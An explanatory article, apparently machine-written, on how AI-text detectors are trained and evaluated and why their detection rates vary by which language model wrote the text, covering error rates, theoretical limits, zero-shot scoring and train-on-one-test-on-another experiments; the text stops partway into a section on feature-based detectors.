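# How the accuracy of AI-text detectors depends on which language model wrote the text

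## How AI-text detectors are trained and how their errors are counted

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of text. Schools use detectors to check essays, journals use them to check submissions and peer reviews, and researchers use them to estimate how much of the web is machine-written. Makers often advertise accuracy of 99% or more, as Dugan, Hwang and colleagues noted in *RAID* (2024), a large shared test set for detectors. But a detector that is right 99% of the time on text from one model may not be as accurate on text from another, because OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen write differently, and their developers release new versions every few months.

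If a detector is 99% accurate in a test that uses one language model's text, part of that result carries over to other models and part may not. The detector can flag a person's writing as AI, and how often it does so doesn't depend on the language model, since no model wrote the text. It can also miss AI text. How often that happens depends on the generator, the model that wrote the text, so it must be measured separately for each generator.

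### Building a trained detector

Most detectors in practical use are trained detectors, meaning classifiers fitted to examples labelled "human" or "AI". The builder starts with human writing, which has to predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022 because anything published since then may contain machine text. For the commercial detector described in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) drew on a pool of about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, more than half of them business and product reviews.

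Next, the builder needs AI texts that match the human ones. Otherwise, the classifier could separate the two groups by topic or length and learn very little about authorship. For a restaurant review, Emi and Spero ask a model to review the same business, with the same star rating and at about the same length. For a student essay, they first ask for a title that fits it, then for a new essay under that title. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes a closer match called an AI rewrite, in which the model rewords the human text while keeping the information.

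Human and AI samples have to match even in trivial things like spacing. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, a paper on another commercial detector, show a dataset of scientific papers in which a human sample is all in lower case, with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI sample has normal capitals and spacing. A classifier could score very well on that dataset just by checking for capital letters.

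The next step is to train the classifier, which is usually a language model of modest size adapted to output a single score. Training raises the score on AI examples and lowers it on human ones. This can take little compute. Ren and colleagues trained each of their own research detectors in about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Emi and Spero add a loop in which they run the first classifier over the large pool of human text, collect the documents it wrongly flags, have language models write matching AI texts, add both to the training data and train again. On human text kept out of training, the share wrongly flagged fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. The loop has no corresponding step for finding generators whose text the classifier misses.

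The last step is to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector calls a text AI-written. The builder scores a batch of human texts from outside the training data and sets the threshold so that only a small share of them exceed it. This step requires no AI text. However, a cautious threshold does not make a weak classifier accurate. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) announced a detector whose public version used a cautious threshold. In OpenAI's evaluation on a hard test set, the classifier caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it six months later.

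Zero-shot detectors work without labelled examples. They use an existing language model to score how predictable a text's wording is, on the premise that machine text is more predictable than human text. Someone still has to choose the scoring model and set a threshold.

Detectors trained this way can be over 99% accurate on text that resembles their training data, according to Ren and colleagues. But Adam and colleagues, who build detectors, call scores on familiar kinds of text "overly optimistic", because detectors that score about the same on them can differ widely on unfamiliar text. OpenAI similarly warned that its own classifier was sometimes extremely confident and wrong on inputs very different from its training data.

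### The builder chooses the models

Developers choose which generators supply the AI half of the data mostly by popularity and ease of access. Four of the eight generators in Emi and Spero's first benchmark were OpenAI's, which they justified with an estimate that ChatGPT had 89% of the market. They left Claude out because it rejected many of their requests and its output needed cleaning by hand, then added it in an update in July 2024. Adam and colleagues generate training text with open models and "popular LLM providers", naming OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their table of training data shows the number of documents in each subject area, from 16 million news items down to 32,000 conversations, but not the number from each generator, so Claude's share of the AI text can't be determined from it.

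Public datasets also cover language models unevenly. All the AI text in HC3 PLUS comes from GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from the first months of ChatGPT. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) still used HC3 PLUS as one of its three datasets. *Reasoning-Aware AIGC Detection via Alignment and Reinforcement* (2026) introduces a collection of about 1.5 million samples that draws on twelve models, including four from OpenAI but none from Anthropic or Google. The four earlier collections that the paper compares it with draw on three to six models each.

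In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) used four small open models and no commercial ones so that others could reproduce the work. They warn against extending their results to closed systems.

Detector builders can reasonably concentrate on popular models. Most AI text presumably comes from them, so a builder with a fixed budget will catch more of it by improving detection of GPT text than by improving detection of text from a model with few users. This leaves people who have to judge text from other models with a less reliable detector, and the problem grows if users switch to those models.

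### Error rates and the threshold

Three rates describe a detector's errors. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as AI. The miss rate is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to flag, and the detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true positive rate, is one minus the miss rate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, write these as probabilities. With $s$ for the score, $\tau$ for the threshold and a subscript $g$ added for the generator:

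$$\text{false positive rate}(\tau) = \Pr[s \ge \tau \mid \text{human}]$$

$$\text{detection rate}_g(\tau) = \Pr[s \ge \tau \mid \text{generator } g]$$

Only the detection rate depends on which language model wrote the text. At a given threshold, a detector has one false positive rate for a given body of human text and a separate detection rate for each language model.

Accuracy, the figure advertisers prefer, combines errors on human texts with errors on AI texts. In *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, Adam and Cui give the example of a detector that flags 5 of 1,000 human texts and misses 10 of 1,000 AI texts. Its false positive rate is 0.5%, its detection rate is 99% and its accuracy is 99.25%. If the AI texts came from a different generator, one the detector catches 40% of the time, accuracy would drop to 69.75% with the same results on human texts. If the test instead had 1,900 human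 texts and only 100 from that second generator, accuracy would be about 96.5%, even though the detector would miss 60 of the 100 AI texts.

Detection rates are easy to misread because they depend on the detector's threshold. Lowering it catches more AI text but also flags more human text, so a detector can reach a high detection rate by making many false accusations. Jabarian and Imas tested an old open detector trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 98% of texts from GPT-4.1, released six years later, but it also flagged 95% of human texts. When they capped its false positive rate, it missed most AI passages, even under the loosest cap they tried.

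Detectors score text on different scales, so comparing them at the same threshold is unfair. In *Who Writes What* (2025), a threshold of 0.5 produced false positive rates from 0% to 99.3% across eight open detectors. For a fair comparison, the tester adjusts each detector's threshold until all of them flag the same share of the same human texts, such as 1%, and then compares how much AI text they catch. Dugan and colleagues set this false positive rate at 5%, but the rate for one commercial detector, ZeroGPT, was at least 16.9% at every threshold.

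Small differences in false-positive rates can also affect a comparison between detectors. *NormDetect* (2026) compares a new detector with Fast-DetectGPT, an established zero-shot detector. Fast-DetectGPT reached its stated detection rate while flagging 21 of 7,521 human documents, or 0.28%, which is 2.8 times the rate the test was calibrated to. When the new detector's threshold was loosened so that it also flagged 21 human documents, the two detectors caught 61.2% and 60.3% of AI texts, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

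Some studies report AUROC instead of choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It shows whether a detector's scores carry any information about a given generator, but it can be high even when the detector catches little AI text at a low false positive rate. For example, a detector that scores every AI text above 95% of human texts and below the other 5% has an AUROC of 0.95. If the threshold is set so that only 1% of human texts exceed it, the detector catches nothing, because every AI text scores below the threshold. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for a real detector, which had an AUROC of 0.89 on one task but caught less than 20% of AI text at a 1% false positive rate.

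A false positive rate depends on the human writing used to measure it. Before the retraining loop, Emi and Spero's classifier flagged 0.55% of human-written news articles and 6.6% of human-written emails. Even at a fixed false positive rate, detection rates for the same model may differ solely because of how it produced the text. When Perrone and Romano held the false positive rate at 1% and kept the same four generators, Fast-DetectGPT caught 91.2% of texts that the models had written from a topic but 30.8% of their rewrites of human originals.

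### What it means to cover a model

A statement that a detector "covers" Claude or Qwen can stand for three different facts.

A claim that a detector covers a particular language model can mean that the builder trained it on that model's text, which does not imply any particular error rate. One open detector in Dugan and colleagues' test was trained on ChatGPT text, and it caught 66.1% of the ChatGPT text in RAID at a 5% false positive rate.

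Saying that a detector covers a language model can mean that somebody tested the detector on that model's text. The result may be poor, and how to interpret it depends on whether the detector was trained on similar text. For this reason, RAID's public leaderboard separates detectors whose developers say they trained on RAID data from the others.

A detector's coverage can also mean the set of generators on which it works at a stated error rate, whether or not its builder trained on them. For instance, it might catch at least 95% of a model's texts while flagging no more than 1% of human writing of the same kind. This is the claim that a user needs. Emi and Spero tested their detector on seven open models whose output was not in its training data, and report detection rates between 99.6% and 100% at a 1% false positive rate. The company was testing its own product, and at least one of the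 seven, Vicuna, is a retrained version of Meta's Llama, so a model can be new to a detector and still be closely related to a familiar one. Still, the result shows that a detector can work on a model it was not trained on.

### How an average hides a weak model

Most published detection rates pool texts from several language models, so they depend on each model's share of the texts. For example, a detector might catch 99% of the texts from a model that its training data covers well, but only 40% from a model that its training data covers poorly. If the first model wrote 900 of 1,000 test texts and the second wrote 100, the pooled detection rate would be 93.1%, although 60 of the 69 missed texts would come from the second model. If users then switched models until each supplied half of the texts, the pooled rate would fall to 69.5%, even though the detector's rate for each model stayed the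 same.

| Mix of AI texts | Caught from the well-covered model | Caught from the poorly covered model | Headline detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 891 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 93.1% |
| 500 and 500 | 495 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 69.5% |

The detector is the same program in both rows, with the same threshold and the same false positive rate.

Real test sets can be as lopsided as the first row. *LLMTrace* (2025) tests whether detectors can mark the machine-written passages in texts of mixed authorship, and OpenAI and Gemini models account for at least 90% of its mixed test set. Two detectors scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on those models, where 1 is perfect, but 0.50 or less on older and smaller open families such as early Llama. *LLMTrace* attributes the gap more to model size than to model family. The low scores would barely change an average over that test set.

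When a benchmark gives every generator equal weight, a high average limits how poorly the detector can do on any one of them. Adam and Cui's benchmark takes 250 texts from each of four popular models in each subject area, and the page reports an average detection rate of 99.6%, broken down by subject and not by model. If all the missed texts came from one model, the detector would still catch 98.4% of that model's texts. If the average were 93%, it could catch as few as 72%. The average sets no lower limit for models outside the benchmark.

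## Why a detector can miss text from a model it was not trained on

A detector can miss a new model's text because the model writes so much like people that no detector could tell their writing apart. It can also miss the text because it learned to recognise habits that the new model doesn't have. More training data helps only in the second case.

### The limit for any detector

How well any detector can do depends on how much human and AI text overlap. The usual measure of this is total variation distance, or TV. Take any set of texts, such as all those that contain a certain phrase, and compare the probability that a human text falls in the set with the probability that an AI text does. TV is the largest gap that any set can produce. With $H$ for human text and $G$ for text from one generator:

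$$\mathrm{TV}(H,G)=\sup_S\,|H(S)-G(S)|$$

It is 0 if people and the model produce exactly the same texts equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

Ren and colleagues use TV to limit a detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the human texts it clears and the AI texts it flags. Every detector divides all possible texts into those it calls human and those it calls AI. If $S$ is the set it calls human, then

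$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12 H(S)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-G(S)\bigr)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bigl(H(S)-G(S)\bigr)\le\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(H,G)}{2}$$

The last step holds because TV is the largest possible value of $H(S)-G(S)$. If TV is 0.9, no detector can have a balanced accuracy above 95%. The detection rate also can't exceed the false positive rate by more than TV, so at a 1% false positive rate the best possible detector would catch at most 91% of that model's text.

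Each generator has its own TV from human writing, and text from a model that writes more like people is harder for every detector to identify. TV can't practically be calculated for real prose, but a good detector's accuracy gives a minimum for it. When Ren and colleagues trained and tested a detector on text from the same model, its balanced accuracy almost always exceeded 89%, which puts TV above 0.78. They classified single sentences from scientific abstracts, and a whole document gives a detector more evidence. For the models they tested, the limit TV sets on accuracy is therefore probably too high to explain most failures on unfamiliar text. One of their detectors, trained on Llama text, caught only 55% of the text from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, although a detector trained on gpt-oss-120b text recognised it well.

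### Many classifiers fit the same training data

According to Ren and colleagues, many different classifiers can perfectly separate human text from a known model's text, but only some of them also separate human text from a new model's text.

The proof starts with a classifier that labels every text correctly, including the new model's. A second classifier is identical except that it labels as "human" some texts that the new model produces but that neither people nor the known model ever would. None of these texts can appear in the training data, so the second classifier also has a perfect training score, but it misses some of the new model's output. The training data gives the builder no reason to prefer the first classifier.

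This proves only that a bad classifier exists, and training might not produce it. The argument also assumes that the detector's design is flexible enough to allow both classifiers, which is presumably true of large neural networks. In practice, a detector tends to learn whichever features best separate its training examples, so whether it works on a new model's text depends on whether that text shares those features.

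### An example with two features

Suppose a detector measures two features of a text, such as how uniform its sentences are and how often it uses certain stock phrases. Both are scaled so that human texts average 0. Model A's texts average 3 on both features. Model B's texts average 3 on the first and 0 on the second, the same as human texts. Within each group of texts, the two features are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1.

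A builder who has human text and model A's text should add the two features together and flag any text whose sum exceeds 3, halfway between the human average of 0 and A's average of 6. The sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the threshold is 2.12 standard deviations from each average, and the rule flags 1.7% of human texts and misses 1.7% of A's. But the average sum for B's texts is equal to the threshold, so the rule misses half of them.

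A rule that used only the first feature would treat A and B alike:

| Rule for flagging a text | Human texts flagged | A's texts missed | B's texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both features above 3 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 50% |
| First feature above 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| First feature above 2.12 | 1.7% | 19% | 19% |

The builder has only A's text, and so has no reason to choose either one-feature rule. At the same false positive rate, using the first feature alone would raise the miss rate on A from 1.7% to 19%. The builder who adds the features has made no mistake, and more testing on human text or A's text would not reveal the problem with B.

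Model B is somewhat harder for any detector to identify than A. Its total variation distance (TV) from human text is 0.87, compared with 0.97 for A, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 93% for B and 98% for A. But the rule learned from A reaches only 74% on B. About 5 points of the drop from 98% occur because B's text is closer to human writing, and the other 19 because the rule was trained on A instead of B. The rule's AUROC on B is still 0.93, so reporting only AUROC would make the problem look mild.

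### Why detectors often work on new models anyway

Real models usually have more in common than A and B. Developers train them on large, overlapping collections of human writing. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the zero-shot detector of that name, assumes that this gives all of them some shared characteristics.

Language models probably acquire more shared habits in post-training, when developers teach them to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, compared models before and after this stage. They gave both versions the same opening from a human-written text and kept only continuations about as long as the human one. The texts were news articles, college essays, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts.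 Pangram, Emi and Spero's commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the continuations from post-trained models but only 9.2% of those from base models, which have not been post-trained. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The post-trained models' continuations also shared fewer and shorter word sequences with a large collection of text from before 2023.

These two detectors mostly recognise the style of an AI assistant, and they miss most machine text without that style. Post-training may make text easier to detect in general. The detectors' makers may also have collected most of their AI examples from chat products, leaving little base-model text in the training data. Either way, a detector that has learned the assistant style has a good chance of detecting text from a new assistant, but a lower chance if the developer trained the model to write differently.

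A model can also take on another model's style through distillation, in which a developer trains it on a stronger model's output. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and op-eds from 34 models made by 11 companies. They then asked five leading models to name the author of each text without a list of candidates. The three most accurate, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from the other eight companies, the best of the three was right only 35% of the time.

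Many of the errors followed a pattern. All three attributed at least 89% of the texts from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, open-weight models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu, to Claude. They attributed most texts from xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. Desai and colleagues call this pattern consistent with reports of distillation. Anthropic has said that Moonshot, Zhipu and others distilled Claude, Elon Musk testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and a US government advisory says that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5.

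A model that doesn't recognise an author may also just name a famous company, and Desai and colleagues think this happened with most of the open-model texts attributed to Claude. They make an exception for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 because the explanations for those texts cite distinctive Claude traits, such as dry wit, far more often than the explanations for texts from earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift. This shift is better evidence than the attributions themselves, since Opus 5.5 and Argon already attributed most texts from the older Kimi K2 to Claude.

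If Kimi K3 writes like Claude, a detector trained on Claude's text should catch much of K3's text without being trained on it, although an attribution study doesn't test that directly. The same detector might do worse on other Kimi versions. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5 texts and 77% of Kimi K2.6 texts to Moonshot, so those versions apparently had their own recognisable style. Models from one developer are often similar, and Ren and colleagues found that their detectors transferred better between Gemini models than between models from different companies. But a developer can change the training data between versions, which can change the model's vocabulary and style.

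### Which differences in style go with lost accuracy

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) looked for the features of language that predict when a detector will fail. They used seven open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, a DeepSeek model, Solar and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model wrote counterparts to 12,000 human texts, split equally among scientific abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions.

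The models wrote the texts in response to six kinds of prompt. One gave only basic details such as a title and length, one added three human examples, and one asked for the style of a given example. Two asked the model to work step by step, and the last asked it to criticise and revise its own draft. For each combination of model, prompt and kind of text, Xia and colleagues trained two detectors, one starting from RoBERTa and the other from DeBERTa, which are both small language models.

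They then measured 80 features of the texts, including verb tenses, pronouns and readability. For each feature, they calculated the difference between human and AI text in the training data and in the test data. The change from one to the other was the feature's shift. For example, if one model uses fewer past-tense verbs than people do and another uses as many as people do, there is a shift in past tense when a detector is trained on the first model and tested on the second. Finally, they checked how closely each shift tracked the detectors' accuracy.

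Detectors trained on Qwen or Solar text did poorly on Llama text, while transfer between the other models was more stable. Across all pairs of models, the accuracy of the DeBERTa detectors correlated most strongly with the shift in past-tense verbs (0.42), followed by personal names (0.38) and numerals (0.36). For the RoBERTa detectors, the strongest correlation was with the shift in the pronoun "it" (0.39), followed by active voice and the pronoun "yourself" (both 0.37). Xia and colleagues report the size of each correlation but not its sign, so we can't tell whether lower accuracy goes with more past tense or less.

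The correlations are moderate. The largest accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy, and Xia and colleagues warn that none of them proves a cause. But they are unlikely to be due to chance, since 15 remained significant for DeBERTa and 28 for RoBERTa after a strict correction for testing 80 features at once.

The two kinds of detector had the same training data, but different features predicted their failures, so a builder can't fix the problem by correcting for one feature such as past tense. We would expect this difference if many classifiers fit the same data.

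In the study, a change of subject could lower accuracy more than a change of model. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts fell to as low as 57% accuracy on news articles by the same model. Accuracy also fell to between 80% and 89% when either the training text or the test text came from the prompt with three human examples. When a detector fails on a new model's text, the cause may therefore be the subject or the prompt, and a tester has to keep both fixed to attribute the failure to the model.

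### Why zero-shot detectors also depend on the generator

Zero-shot detectors aren't trained on labelled examples of AI text, so they can't overfit to the wrong model, but their accuracy still depends on how closely their scoring model resembles the model that wrote the text.

A language model reads text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Fast-DetectGPT uses these probabilities in three steps:

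1. At each position in the text, it keeps the preceding words fixed and draws alternative tokens from a language model's predictions, 10,000 by default.
2. It uses the scoring model to calculate the log probability of the actual text and of the alternatives. This takes a single pass through the text, because the preceding words are the same for all of them.
3. It subtracts the average for the alternatives from the figure for the actual text, then divides by their standard deviation.

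With $x$ for the text, $p$ for the scoring model's probability, and $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation over the alternatives, the score is

$$d(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}$$

Bao and colleagues found that machine text typically scored around 3 in their tests and human text close to 0. They reason that a model tends to choose statistically likely tokens, while a person chooses words to express a particular meaning.

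Fast-DetectGPT works best when the model that wrote the text also scores it. Bao and colleagues tested this with five open models and got an average AUROC of 0.989. When one of them, GPT-Neo, scored the text from all five, the average was 0.968, with 0.998 on its own text and 0.940 on text from the larger GPT-NeoX. The effect was stronger in DetectGPT, an older method. Also with GPT-Neo scoring, its AUROC was 0.98 on GPT-Neo's text and between 0.84 and 0.86 on text from each of the other four. Detecting text from commercial models generally requires a substitute scoring model, because the companies don't release their own. With GPT-Neo as the substitute, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.96 on ChatGPT text and 0.91 on GPT-4 text.

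*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) introduced Binoculars, a detector that uses two scoring models to deal with the effect of the prompt. If someone asks for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain surprising words whether a person or a model writes it. A detector that sees the answer but not the prompt may take these words as a sign of a human author.

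Binoculars therefore compares how surprising the text is with how surprising a machine's own choices would be at the same points. It first calculates the text's log-perplexity, the average of $-\log p$ over its tokens, using an open model called Falcon-7B-Instruct. It then takes the next-token predictions of a close relative, Falcon-7B, and calculates how surprising they are on average to Falcon-7B-Instruct. This second figure is the log cross-perplexity. The score is the ratio of the two:

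$$B=\frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}}$$

Binoculars flags a text as machine-written if its score is below 0.901, the threshold Hans and colleagues set. GPT-4's paragraph about a capybara had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. But its cross-perplexity was also high, so its score was only 0.73 and Binoculars correctly flagged it.

Binoculars caught more than 90% of the texts from ChatGPT and several other models at a false positive rate of 0.01%, so a scoring model can help detect text from unrelated generators. But Hans and colleagues explain that the score reflects how likely the text is to have come from "a similar language model". If a generator's word choices are as hard for Binoculars' Falcon scoring models to predict as a person's, Binoculars will classify its text as human.

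Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *DivScore*, put this dependence into a formula. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With $P$ for human text, $Q'$ for the generator and $Q$ for the scoring model, they argue that a detector's AUROC rises with

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q')-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q')$$

The first term is large when the generator writes unlike people, and the second is large when it writes unlike the scoring model. So the same detector can give different results for two generators whose text is equally far from human writing. The theorem applies to detectors that score a text by its likelihood alone. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars adjust the likelihood, so the theorem is only a rough guide for them.

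Their results vary a great deal by generator. On one collection of legal texts, Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC for Binoculars of 0.98 on DeepSeek-V3 but 0.55 on DeepSeek-R1, from the same developer. On GPT-4o it was 0.38, so Binoculars usually scored GPT-4o's text as more human than the human text. Subject matter also affects the results, since Binoculars reached 0.95 on GPT-4o in a second legal collection. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports variation outside specialist writing too, with Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on news text ranging from 0.55 for a small DeepSeek model to 0.82 for a small Llama model.

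One remedy is to make the scoring model behave more like the generator. In *kNNProxy*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2026) collect text from the target model and store short passages with the token that followed each one. When their detector scores a new text, it looks up similar passages and shifts the scoring model's predictions towards the tokens that followed them. They report an average AUROC of 0.99 on eight recent commercial models, compared with 0.89 for Fast-DetectGPT with a fixed scoring model. But whoever runs the detector still has to know which models to cover and collect text that reflects how each one writes.

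## Experiments that train on one model and test on another

The most direct way to study unseen models is to train a detector on text from one language model, then compare its accuracy on text from that model with its accuracy on text from another. The tester gives both models the same prompts and uses the same human texts in both tests. Because the detector and its threshold also stay the same, any drop in accuracy on the second model means that the detector missed more of that model's texts.

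### Thirteen models and a detector for each

Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, ran an early experiment of this kind with 13 models: GPT-1, four sizes of GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's first Llama, and four open models from the GPT-Neo and GPT-J series. They collected 5,000 human texts from each of three sources: news articles, film reviews and Wikipedia. Each model continued each text from its first 20 tokens, and they cut the results to about 120 tokens, or fewer than 100 words. They then trained a separate detector for each model and source, starting each time from ELECTRA, a small language model.

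On text from the model that supplied its training data, a detector was right about 95% of the time. To measure how much it lost on another model, Pu and colleagues compared it with the detector trained on that other model:

$$\text{Acc-Gap}=\mathrm{Acc}_N(D_N)-\mathrm{Acc}_N(D_M)$$

Here $D_M$ is the detector trained on model $M$ and $D_N$ is the one trained on model $N$. Both classify the same mixture of human texts and texts from $N$. For example, the GPT-3 detector had a gap of 3.64 percentage points on GPT-4's news texts. The test set had 500 human and 500 AI texts, so the GPT-3 detector made about 36 more mistakes than the GPT-4 detector.

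Detectors trained on text from a mid-sized model usually worked on text from a larger model in the same family, and sometimes did better than detectors trained on the larger model. On news texts from GPT-2 XL, the detector trained on the smaller GPT-2 large beat the one trained on XL by 4.4 points. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was somewhat weaker. Pu and colleagues suggest that a smaller model leaves traces in its text similar to those of the larger model, but a wider range of them, so a detector trained on the smaller model can recognize text from both.

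The GPT-2 large detector also beat the XL detector on GPT-2 large's texts, by 4.9 points, so it may just have been the better detector, whichever of the two models wrote the text. The two Llama detectors show the same pattern with smaller gaps. Pu and colleagues checked their results by resampling the test texts, which doesn't show how much a detector's performance would vary between training runs. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are a clearer case of related models whose texts differ, because the detector trained on each model did best on that model's text. On news, the gap was 3.6 points in one direction and 5.5 in the other.

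None of the detectors worked on all 13 models. A detector trained on GPT-3 text worked fairly well on GPT-4 text, and vice versa, but detectors trained on text from the older and open models did not work well on either.

### Leaving models out of a mixed training set

Most detector builders train on text from several models, so Pu and colleagues also trained a detector on an equal mixture of text from all 13, then repeated the training with some models removed. The table gives accuracy on news texts, where guessing would score 50%.

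| Removed from the mixture | GPT-4 | GPT-3 | Llama 13B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.2% | 87.0% | 84.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4 and Llama 13B | 84.6% | 87.2% | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 42.7% | 52.3% | 83.5% | 83.7% |
| Both Llama models | 93.2% | 91.4% | 80.8% | 82.6% |

When Pu and colleagues removed GPT-4's text from the training data but kept GPT-3's, accuracy on GPT-4's text fell by only 3.6 points. When they removed GPT-3's text as well, accuracy on GPT-4's text fell from 88.2% to 42.7%. Leaving out only GPT-4's text could save a detector's builder money, since those texts had cost the researchers about $450.

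With equal numbers of human and AI texts, an accuracy of 42.7% means that the detection rate was 14.6 percentage points below the false positive rate. The detector, trained on the other 11 models, therefore flagged human news articles more often than GPT-4's. The drop on film reviews was smaller, from 94.4% to 62.8%.

Removing both Llama models from the training mixture lowered performance on Llama text by only 3 to 4 points. Post-training probably explains much of the difference. Of the 13 models, only GPT-4 and the version of GPT-3 in the experiment, text-davinci-003, had been post-trained, and the other 11 were base models. Removing GPT-3 and GPT-4 therefore left no post-trained text in the mixture, while removing the Llama models still left plenty of base-model text. Anand and colleagues found the reverse pattern in commercial detectors, which catch text from post-trained models and miss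 most text from base models.

The fall to 42.7% shows how badly a detector can do when its training data lacks a whole kind of text. A detector trained on text from today's chat models is unlikely to have such a gap, so the figure is a poor guide to how a detector will do on the next release of a familiar assistant.

Training a detector on texts from more models can lower its accuracy on one of them. In the last row of the table, accuracy on GPT-4 rose by 5 points when the Llama texts were removed from the training data. A detector trained on both kinds of AI text may fit each less closely than a detector trained on only one. The effect did not appear on film reviews, where accuracy on GPT-4 stayed at 94.4%.

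In *M4GT-Bench*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024) left one model at a time out of the training data and tested the detector on that model's texts. Their RoBERTa detector was 99.3% accurate when its training data included every model. When they left out BLOOMz, an open multilingual model, the detector caught only 60% of BLOOMz's texts and was 60% accurate on a mixture of those texts and human ones.

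The detector had trouble catching BLOOMz's text because it was so unlike the other models' text, not because it read like human writing. Volunteers who tried to identify the models noticed that BLOOMz's texts often contained strings of numbers or ended in a repeated "YES" or "NO". When Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to name the model behind each text, BLOOMz was the easiest to recognise.

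Leaving any of the other five models out of training also reduced accuracy, to between 78% and 83%. The detector still caught at least 97% of the omitted model's text, but the published figures imply that it also flagged between 34% and 42% of the human texts as machine-written. These false positives account for nearly all of the drop in accuracy. The human texts in this test came from a separate batch, from which Wang and colleagues had removed stray line breaks and similar marks. If the detector had learned to associate those marks with human authors, it would tend to flag the cleaned texts. Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors generalise poorly to unseen models, but for the RoBERTa detector, their results support this only for BLOOMz.

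### A separate detector for each family

A developer could train a separate detector for each language model or model family instead of one detector for all of them. Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, tried both per-model and per-family detectors. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Phi, Mistral, Qwen and Falcon families, plus OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. Each detector learned to distinguish text by its own model or family from all other text, including text by other models. The combined system labelled a text AI-written if any detector gave it a score of 0.5 or more.

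With 21 specialists, one per model, the system caught 98.8% of AI texts but was only 71.3% accurate, because it flagged about 61% of human texts as AI. With six specialists, one for each open family and one for GPT-4.1 nano, it caught 96.1% of AI texts, flagged about 38% of human texts and was 80.6% accurate. An existing open detector, which Gromadzki and colleagues had not trained, was 88% accurate on the same test.

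Part of the problem is that false positives add up. If the 21 specialists made their mistakes independently, each would need to flag only 4.4% of human texts for the whole system to flag 61%. The specialists also had a harder task than an ordinary detector. A Llama specialist has to distinguish Llama's text from Qwen's as well as from a person's, and many of the signs that a Llama text is machine-written presumably appear in Qwen's text too. In validation tests, the family specialists' accuracy ranged from 80.5% for Qwen to 91.0% for Llama.

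A single detector trained on all 21 models did far better, classifying 99.6% of tokens correctly. This figure is measured per token and the others per text, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is probably too wide for that difference to explain.

Pu and colleagues had also combined separate detectors, but by majority vote, and their system failed in the opposite way. It was 50.6% accurate on GPT-4's news texts, no better than guessing, because the detectors for the older and open models outvoted the few that recognised GPT-4. Their detector trained on the mixture reached 88.2%. In both studies, training a detector on pooled texts worked better than combining the verdicts of separate detectors.

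Gromadzki and colleagues suggest that a family specialist may generalise better to new models from its family. They did not test this, because every model in their test set was also in the training data.

### Two feature-based detectors on later models

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on text from models released after the detectors' training data was compiled. The detectors classify a text using only 30 measurements of it, such as the number of paragraphs, the share of pronouns and how much sentence length varies, which makes it possible to see what a decision was based on.

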